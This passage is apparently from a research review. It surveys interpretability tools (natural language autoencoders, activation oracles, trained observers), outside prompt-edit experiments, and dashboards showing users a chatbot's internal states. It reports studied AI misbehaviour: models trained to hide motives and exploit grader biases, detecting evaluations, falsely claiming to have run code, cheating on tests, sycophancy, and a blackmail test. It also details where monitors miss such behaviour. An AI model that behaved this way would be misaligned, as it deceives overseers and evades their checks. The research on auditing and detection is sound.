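In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld objected that accurately rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that set off the activation, and also claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. If the list gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the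 reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether either claim was true.

A short proof makes a similar point. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, considers any reversible rule σ for exchanging one text for another, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. If V applies the rule to every description and R reverses it before rebuilding, then

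(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. The rebuilt activations, and therefore the FVE, are exactly the same as before, but a human reader now gets the wrong animal every time. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out. Other evidence can, and the paraphrase tests suggest that the Claude NLAs don't use such a code.

Two NLAs can get almost the same score even when one makes far fewer true claims. In a July 2026 experiment, reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They gave one the usual warm start and warm-started the other on descriptions they had told Claude to make false. The two reached FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, but 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The normal NLA's share of true claims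 had fallen from 21% during its main training.

One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A description can therefore score well with a few correct words and many false ones. The main training removes some useless material. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with a sentence demanding that Carthage be destroyed, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 rounds of training.

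NLAs do better on a different test, in which researchers edit a description and watch the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the "mouse" edit might just make the word "mouse" more likely, so they also asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions showed a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and added the resulting difference to the model. It gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not pushed it towards any particular number. The effect is fragile, since small changes in the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the experiment doesn't appear to work through the public API.

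Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection but doubt that the experiment identifies a belief about rewards. The added difference encodes the meaning of the edit, so the model may be reacting as it would to a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised.

The same doubt applies to the rhyme. The reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, so the difference between the activations for a "mouse" text and a "rabbit" text might push the model towards mice even if the original description was wrong. The rabbit claim is credible because earlier research, using another method, found Claude Haiku 3.5 planning its rhyme in the same poem.

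*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) leaves this gap open too. Vitenko edited descriptions of a small reasoning model's activations at 35 points where the model was about to double-check its work, so that the descriptions predicted the next step of the solution instead. Adding the average resulting difference in activations at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on school mathematics problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written texts unconnected to the model's activations would have worked as well. The NLA also rebuilt activations much less accurately for written reasoning (FVE 0.30) than for web pages and chats (FVE 0.63).

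The objection therefore holds against the reconstruction score, which does little to show whether a particular statement is true. It is weaker against claims that researchers have tested separately, such as the one about the tool result. But some of the most important claims are very hard to test. For example, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of the real conversations examined. This rate fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they altered the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only tracked artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. Nobody has a record of what the model believed to compare with the description.

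Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement. An NLA also covers one layer at a time and doesn't show how the model combines information across layers.

### Invented details

Claims about the text the model was reading are easier to check, and many are false. The NLA's description of the carrot poem included "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA, which are 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about people and other named things, and 24% for details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes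 and give little weight to single statements.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. For the four released NLAs they tested, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. For instance, a source might give a singer's real name, and the description would give several different names, all wrong. The measure may be slightly harsh, because a true claim about the model's plans could also lack support in the text.

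The descriptions were still useful. A language model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the source from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, but also contained more unsupported claims.

Flow-NLA, the proposed remedy, changes what the verbaliser earns rewards for. For example, an activation might point up, down, left or right, and a description might establish only that it is horizontal. This narrows the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that has to give a single best guess. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the blur. If the blurred copy could be either "up" or "right",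 the word "horizontal" now shows that it is "right", and the verbaliser earns a reward for including it.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on facts about the text, standard NLA | Accuracy on facts about the text, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

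Flow-NLA made the writing clearer and reduced unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points, but most of the claims were still unsupported. Accuracy on questions about the source text barely fell.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on each claim by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Even so, the result suggests that the reconstruction score depends mostly on the text's general subject.

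Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study so that chosen information stays easy to read. During training, small predictors try to recover this information from the model's activations, and the model is penalised when they fail. In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small model, the share of words listed by an NLA that were actually in the text rose from 6% to 44%. A separate probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, up from 82%, where guessing would give 50%.

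The probe is the more useful result because it lets a reader check a claim against something other than the NLA's own text. When Dingeto inserted false words into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time. Without the special training, it did no better than chance. But developers have to choose the information in advance and build the method into training, so a deployer can't add it to a finished model. The probe also shows only what an activation contains, and altering the activations barely changed the model's behaviour.

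*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests NLAs on tasks closer to an auditor's work. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With nearly all of the 32 wordings tried, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The descriptions evidently included information that was in the model's activations but missing from its direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, so an NLA can add less on these questions when the model is stronger.

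Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLA activations from many layers and from earlier in the text. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. The resulting NLA beat the standard one on most tests and made substantially fewer false claims. But when they rewarded true claims throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague, which avoids errors by leaving out details a reader could check. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA invented connections to Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained on truthfulness throughout described an academic event, "likely university setting".

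Neither the changes nor longer training helped with the question of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which was the question closest to a rejected applicant's. On some other tests, scores fell during later training even as reconstruction kept improving.

Denamganaï tested how well readers could tell a true account of a conversation from false ones. Language models and other automated readers stood in for people, and they ranked the true account against versions with one or two altered claims. Scores were set so that 0% meant uninformed guessing and 100% meant a perfect ranking. A language model that read the NLA's description scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect from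 Šekrst and Geld's argument.

In the same study, a simple probe could detect from an activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. It is a copy of the model under study, with extra training to take an activation and a question together as input. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction the model had received, so it doesn't need a reconstructor.

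A direct question is convenient, but it gives the oracle something to guess from. If someone asks whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker, the oracle can produce a believable answer without drawing on the activation. An NLA isn't asked a question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to what its descriptions mention unprompted. In their tests of oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about an answer on electronic locks, gave a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. In Denamganaï's test of true and false accounts, a reader given an oracle's answer scored 19%, still far below a reader given the conversation.

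### How to label a description for a lay reader

An NLA's description is generated text, like a self-explanation, so its claims need checking. Its advantage over a self-explanation is that the verbaliser works from the activation alone, which gives it less opportunity than the original model to construct a plausible reason from the whole conversation. In an experiment with a model that Anthropic had given a hidden motive, AI investigators using an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools. NLAs are therefore useful for finding hypotheses, provided that the investigator can test them.

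A lay reader usually can't, so the label has to show which claims someone else has tested. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part about what the activation does. They would mark claims of the second kind as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also want the error rate for checkable claims to accompany every description, as a minimum estimate of how often the uncheckable ones are wrong. For the rigged tool, such a label might look like this:

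| Part of the label | Text for the reader |
|---|---|
| Source | A second AI model generated this description from one moment of Claude's internal activity. It is not a record of Claude's thoughts. |
| Tested | Claude had calculated 491 before it used the tool, and relied on that result. A separate analysis supports this. |
| Not tested | The description also refers to deception. Nobody has confirmed this. |
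| Error rate | In tests on other texts, about 64% of claims about general themes were correct, and about 24% of claims about details. |

The FVE should not appear on the label as a confidence score, because many readers would take 0.70 to mean 70% accurate. The label should also warn that a topic missing from the description may still have affected the answer. In Denamganaï's experiment, the descriptions never mentioned the hint, even when it had caused the answer.

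Only the provider of a closed model could produce such a label, and it would have to choose which moments to describe. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Readers would need to know who selected the descriptions they see, and how.

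## Does looking inside a model reveal more than experimenting on it from outside?

A prompt-edit experiment runs two versions of a prompt many times, with a single change between them, and compares how often the model does something in each. It needs no access to the model's internals. If the rate changes a lot, whatever the experimenter changed was one of the causes. Hint tests work the same way, except that the tester chooses the cause and adds it to the prompt. Explaining something a model did in an ordinary conversation is harder, because nobody knows the cause beforehand.

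### Experiments on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of investigation. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of a large set of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
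3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects new answers and compares the rates, repeating this for 5 to 15 different edits.
4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

A user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

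This is a fall of 83 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves such a difference, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.87 × 0.13/30 + 0.03 × 0.97/30) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points, so the fall is far too large to be chance. A fall from 26 to 22 would be 13 points with a standard error of 10, and could easily be chance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changes it by at most 15, and leave out the cases in between.

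Further edits narrowed down the cause:

| What the agent changed | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| Removed the rest of the script | 93% |
| Added a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Asked Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Renamed the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Renamed them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed only "max" | 17% |
| Renamed only "min" | 7% |
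| Renamed them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The error depends mostly on having two names that together suggest the ends of a range. A programmer could act on this by choosing other names. The experiments don't show how the names lead to the error inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as established, because the agent's written explanation may be partly wrong or miss other causes.

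An experiment can also contradict a chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Do internal tools improve predictions?

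Karvonen and colleagues used their experiments to test sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). A language model acting as an observer read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some observers had only the transcript, while others could also query one of the three tools up to five times. As in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, better predictions would count in the tool's favour.

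The table covers 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma-3-27B's prompts. The score, AUROC, is the chance that an observer gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen effective edit than to a randomly chosen ineffective one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 as observer | Gemini 3.1 Pro as observer | Claude Opus 4.8 as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
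| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any observer's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, with or without a chain of thought. The result stayed the same when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and the amount of text each query covered, and when they put back the edits they had filtered out for having vague or mixed causes. It also stayed the same after they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

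The tools did affect the observers' predictions. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones. The descriptions mainly made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

In one case the NLA misled Opus. A user had asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised a false explanation of a piece of code, and Opus corrected its prediction.

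The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A language model searched the NLA descriptions that Opus requested for statements that one caused the other, and found them for 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token raised this only to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001.

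This is to be expected if, as Šekrst and Geld argue, an NLA is rewarded for identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the cause is in the activations but the tools fail to extract it, or whether finding it requires tracing the model's computation.

The test did not cover that kind of tracing. Observers could read activations but not change them, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. This ruled out activation patching, which provides some of the best internal evidence about causes. Nobody knows how high a perfect observer would score, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

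The test also only stands in for the cases that matter most, since anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need to predict its result. Internal tools would be most valuable for questions that no prompt edit can settle, and they might do better on those. But people have less reason to trust a tool on such questions if it adds nothing on the ones they can check.

Another defence of these tools is that they help researchers form hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had led researchers to a cause, including Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. People who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still,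 a deployer with a puzzling output could start by asking a capable model for possible causes and testing them.

### Why the same tools did better in audits

Internal tools have a better record at finding hidden behaviour. To test for this, researchers train a model to behave unusually and conceal it, then measure how often an investigator discovers the behaviour with and without a tool.

The hidden-motive experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which investigators with an NLA did better than those without one, was an audit of this type. The model had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the automated graders used to train AI models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases without admitting it. Successful investigators got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found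 NLA descriptions that referred to a known grader bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a component for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of grader bias.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared more tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses, and it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model.

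The benefit of internal tools depended on how the model was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations instead. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best tool, which worked from outside, had another model write many openings for the hidden-behaviour model to continue as plain text. It raised overall success to 58.0%.

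Even the successes may overstate how much looking inside a model reveals, because training on one narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training, using the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. One model had acquired a preference for cats. When the researchers added the average difference between the two sets of activations to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". An agent given this kind of information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only send prompts. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

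In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a model is trained affects how well tools that look inside it can detect the resulting behaviour, even when that behaviour is equally strong. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, favour Italian food or mention submarines in military conversations. Within each group, the models showed the behaviour about equally often, but the tools did much better on some than on others. Models trained more realistically were often among the hardest to read.

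Whether looking inside helps also depends on the type of cause. A hidden behaviour often shows up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, such as a secret word the model has learned not to reveal, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt. Finding that the model had registered "max" and "min" would not have shown that these names, rather than something else in the 50-line script, had caused the mistake.

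### Training models to predict themselves

If a model could accurately predict the effect of an edit, a user could ask it instead of running the experiment. Current models can do this only to a limited extent. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found systematic mistakes even on simple questions of this kind. Reinforcement learning improved the answers of three families of open models, but the improvement did not seem to come consistently from the models' access to their own decision process.

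Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of results from CHIVE. In each example, the model saw one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and learned to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new conversations and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript.

The training also carried over to hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, a user described a personal dispute and gave an opinion on who was at fault, and the model agreed. It then had to say whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still said yes too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed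 its answer.

Training models to give full explanations worked less well. Before training, the explanations did not help observers predict the effect of edits. After training, they helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had found that explanations helped with every model it tested, but mostly for choices based on a short list of facts. The CHIVE conversations were longer and the behaviour was odd, which may explain the difference. These conversations may also be closer to the cases where a user would want an explanation.

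To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, and then both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. The training had apparently taught them facts about a model's behaviour that another model could learn equally well.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reached a different conclusion. The study added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights and activations as the assistant that talks to users, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it, while the observer reported that the claim was false.

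The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour, including giving in to a user's opinion, lying and cheating on programming tasks:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

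Most of the observer's advantage came from learning to predict replies and infer hidden instructions. The researchers added CHIVE-style experiments in a second stage to teach the observer to reason before answering. This raised its score when reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that read the transcript.

Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights gives the observer privileged access. But both models scored well below the outside model that did not have this training. The training may have suited them badly, so the gap between them and the observer is weaker evidence than it appears.

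Internal access did help with another task in the same study, choosing the best description of a reply before the assistant had written it. An activation oracle was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for an outside model. The oracle had been specially trained to predict behaviour, and anyone could get the answer by running the prompt. Even so, the result shows that activations can contain useful information that isn't yet in the text.

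The observer is a promising way to give users a second account that doesn't depend on the assistant admitting a fault. So far it has been tested on one model and on questions with a fixed set of answers, and the cheating test had only 40 examples. Nobody has measured whether its longer explanations are true.

### What experiments from outside miss

An experiment can explain only behaviour that someone has noticed and can reproduce. If a model does something in 1% of its answers to a prompt, a sample of 30 answers won't include it about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). CHIVE leaves out anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, because measuring rarer behaviour would take many more runs.

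Behaviour with a rare trigger is harder still to find. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it in 1,000 random prompts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Better prompts can help. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by ordinary questioning, and none of the internal tools helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. This worked because the model could generate its own trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that some triggers may be detectable in activations even though the model can't put them into words, and internal methods could then succeed where prompting fails.

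Experiments can also mislead if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it did. Experimenters can treat such descriptions as a warning that their results may not apply to ordinary use, but the absence of such descriptions doesn't show that the model suspected nothing. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA missed this even at neighbouring tokens. Experimenters can also reduce the problem without looking inside the model, by making their prompts more like real requests.

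Some events can't be repeated. An agent may have deleted a file after reading a web page that has since changed, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. Even with the original prompt and model, rerunning the prompt shows how often something happens, but not what happened on a particular occasion. If a recruitment model rejects the same applicant in 3 of 30 runs, changing the application can show what affects that rate, but the actual rejection may have depended on words chosen by chance early in the model's reasoning.

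Internal methods have an advantage here. A provider that still has the model and the full text of the original run, including the chain of thought, can feed that text through the model again and recover essentially the same activations. It can then examine the run that actually led to the rejection and test possible causes by intervening at particular points. A deployer using a closed model can make this investigation possible by saving the complete prompt, output, settings and model version.

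## What happens when ordinary users are shown a model's internal states?

In most experiments with tools that read a model's internal states, researchers and other AI models interpreted the results. An ordinary user has a few minutes, no training in the subject and usually no way to check whether a reading is accurate. Between 2024 and 2026, four studies showed internal states to such users. TalkTuner displayed a chatbot's inferences about its user, two later interfaces displayed scores for the chatbot's own character, and PatchLens let people alter activations.

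### TalkTuner: the chatbot's guesses about its user

A chatbot may infer traits such as a user's age or education from their messages and adjust its answers without telling them. In 2024, researchers at Harvard built TalkTuner, the first chatbot interface to show users a model's internal states. It displayed the model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation.

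The researchers trained probes to read each attribute from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the dashboard updated the probes' confidence after every turn. Users could also overrule a guess with a button that added a direction to the model's activations, pushing it towards the chosen category, and then regenerate the reply. With the setting on "male", the chatbot recommended more masculine clothes. When the researchers pushed the model towards treating the user as upper class, it suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments, and a stronger push raised the prices further.

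The probes that read an attribute most accurately weren't the best at controlling it, so the researchers trained a second set for the buttons. The reading and the button next to it therefore used different directions, even though they had the same label. If a reply changes after someone presses "male", the model can evidently use something related to gender, but the change doesn't prove that the displayed guess shaped the earlier reply.

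Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns, its readings of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. If mistakes about the three attributes were independent, just over half of users would see at least one mistake about themselves (1 − 0.78³).

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them, or by how accurate that model was. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again. The dashboard also helped people find stereotyped behaviour, such as shorter and less detailed answers for women than for men. Finding it often lowered their trust in the chatbot, which is sensible if the pattern is real, but one regenerated answer can't establish a pattern. The study mainly recorded people's reactions and did not test whether the dashboard helped them predict what the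 chatbot would do.

### Neural Transparency: predicting a chatbot's character

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display that describes the chatbot instead of the user. It is for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. An instruction to "be supportive" might produce a chatbot that never disagrees, and the designer may not find out until later.

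The interface scored each system prompt on eight traits, using trait directions from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each trait had two opposite labels, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". A circular chart had a wedge for each label, and a longer wedge meant the model would probably show more of that trait. Desirable traits were green, harmful ones red and neutral ones grey.

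Eighty American adults wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support and rated the traits they expected it to have. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and could revise the instructions as they went. Forty-two of them saw the chart before chatting, while the others saw only definitions of the traits.

Participants' expectations differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 labels the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. They did have some idea what their instructions would do, since their ratings were positively correlated with the scores on every trait (0.68 for empathy). The errors were mostly about the level of a trait, which depended on the researchers' scale. Participants rating a trait out of 10 couldn't know that the top of the scale was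 the highest score reached by prompts written to bring out that trait. The researchers accept that converting coarse ratings to this scale may have exaggerated the errors.

The chart did not change what people did. Both groups wrote about 1.6 versions of their instructions on average, and their final chatbots had similar scores. People who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

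Participants who saw the chart also reported more trust in their chatbot at the end than those who did not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = .042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The chart group had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it is not clearly a benefit, because the chatbots people trusted more were no better.

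The chart served as a warning for one participant, who had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave these little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. But the score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, was the least reliable of the eight, although the chart showed them all as the same kind of wedge. When the researchers requested different levels of hallucination, the requested level explained only 34% of the variation in the score, compared with 73% to 90% for empathy, toxicity and three other traits.

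### Scores that change during a conversation

A chart based on the system prompt can't show how a chatbot changes during a conversation. In their 2026 study, Karny and colleagues recalculated six trait scores after every user message, this time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second panel plotted each score over the conversation. A note below each message, such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic", showed which trait's score had changed most since the previous turn, however small the change.

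The 246 participants each completed two sessions. In each, they read a chatbot's system prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant and the other was a bold character willing to role-play. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a static chart based on the system prompt and 80 to the live display.

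The researchers converted ratings and scores to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error as

error = √((g₁² + … + g₆²) / 6)

where each g is the gap between the person's rating and the model's score for one trait. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.3 on five traits and by 1.2 on the sixth has an error of 0.56, although the average gap is only 0.45.

In the first session, talking to the chatbot raised the average error from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. An error of 0.1 equals one point on the original scale.

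The second session tested the displays. The researchers expressed differences between groups as

d = (average error with the display − average error without it) / standard deviation

so a negative d means that people with the display made smaller errors. For ratings after the conversation, d was −0.36 for the two displays together compared with no display. This is a modest improvement. If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would beat a random person without one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The live display also beat the static one, with a d of −0.32, when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the whole conversation. It had no significant advantage when they used the final score instead. The benefit of a display was concentrated in conversations with the role-playing character, whose scores moved around more.

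Before the conversation, the displays together had a larger effect (d = −0.49). But participants had the chart beside the rating form at that point, so the result largely shows that they could read the chart.

These results depend on treating the model's scores as the right answers, and the same scores were on the screen. Karny and colleagues reply that people could not simply copy them, because the final task required a judgment about the whole conversation. That is true, but people who believed the display would still tend to have smaller errors, whether or not the display described the chatbot's behaviour correctly.

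One participant, who asked for advice about making friends and getting into audiobook narration, ignored the display, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counted this as a very large error because the model's empathy score was negative on every turn. But the researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, so the rating may have been right as a judgment of how the chatbot had treated the user. The score would matter more if it predicted a colder reply later, which the study did not test.

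Another case is more favourable to the scores. A participant who saw the static chart, which indicated mild empathy, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The model's empathy score had dropped sharply when the conversation turned to retirement savings and stayed low. The participant couldn't see these later scores, but their impression from the text matched them.

The researchers fitted a line between scores and requested trait levels. They also asked three people, one of them an author, to rate 60 of the instructions meant to produce those levels. On a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. In simulated conversations, messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score in the expected direction. For the assistant, the average shift was 0.66 for empathy but only 0.06 for sycophancy. Either the model was hard to push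 into sycophancy or the score was not very sensitive to it, and the simulation can't distinguish the two. This uncertainty matters because a user can easily mistake flattery for good advice.

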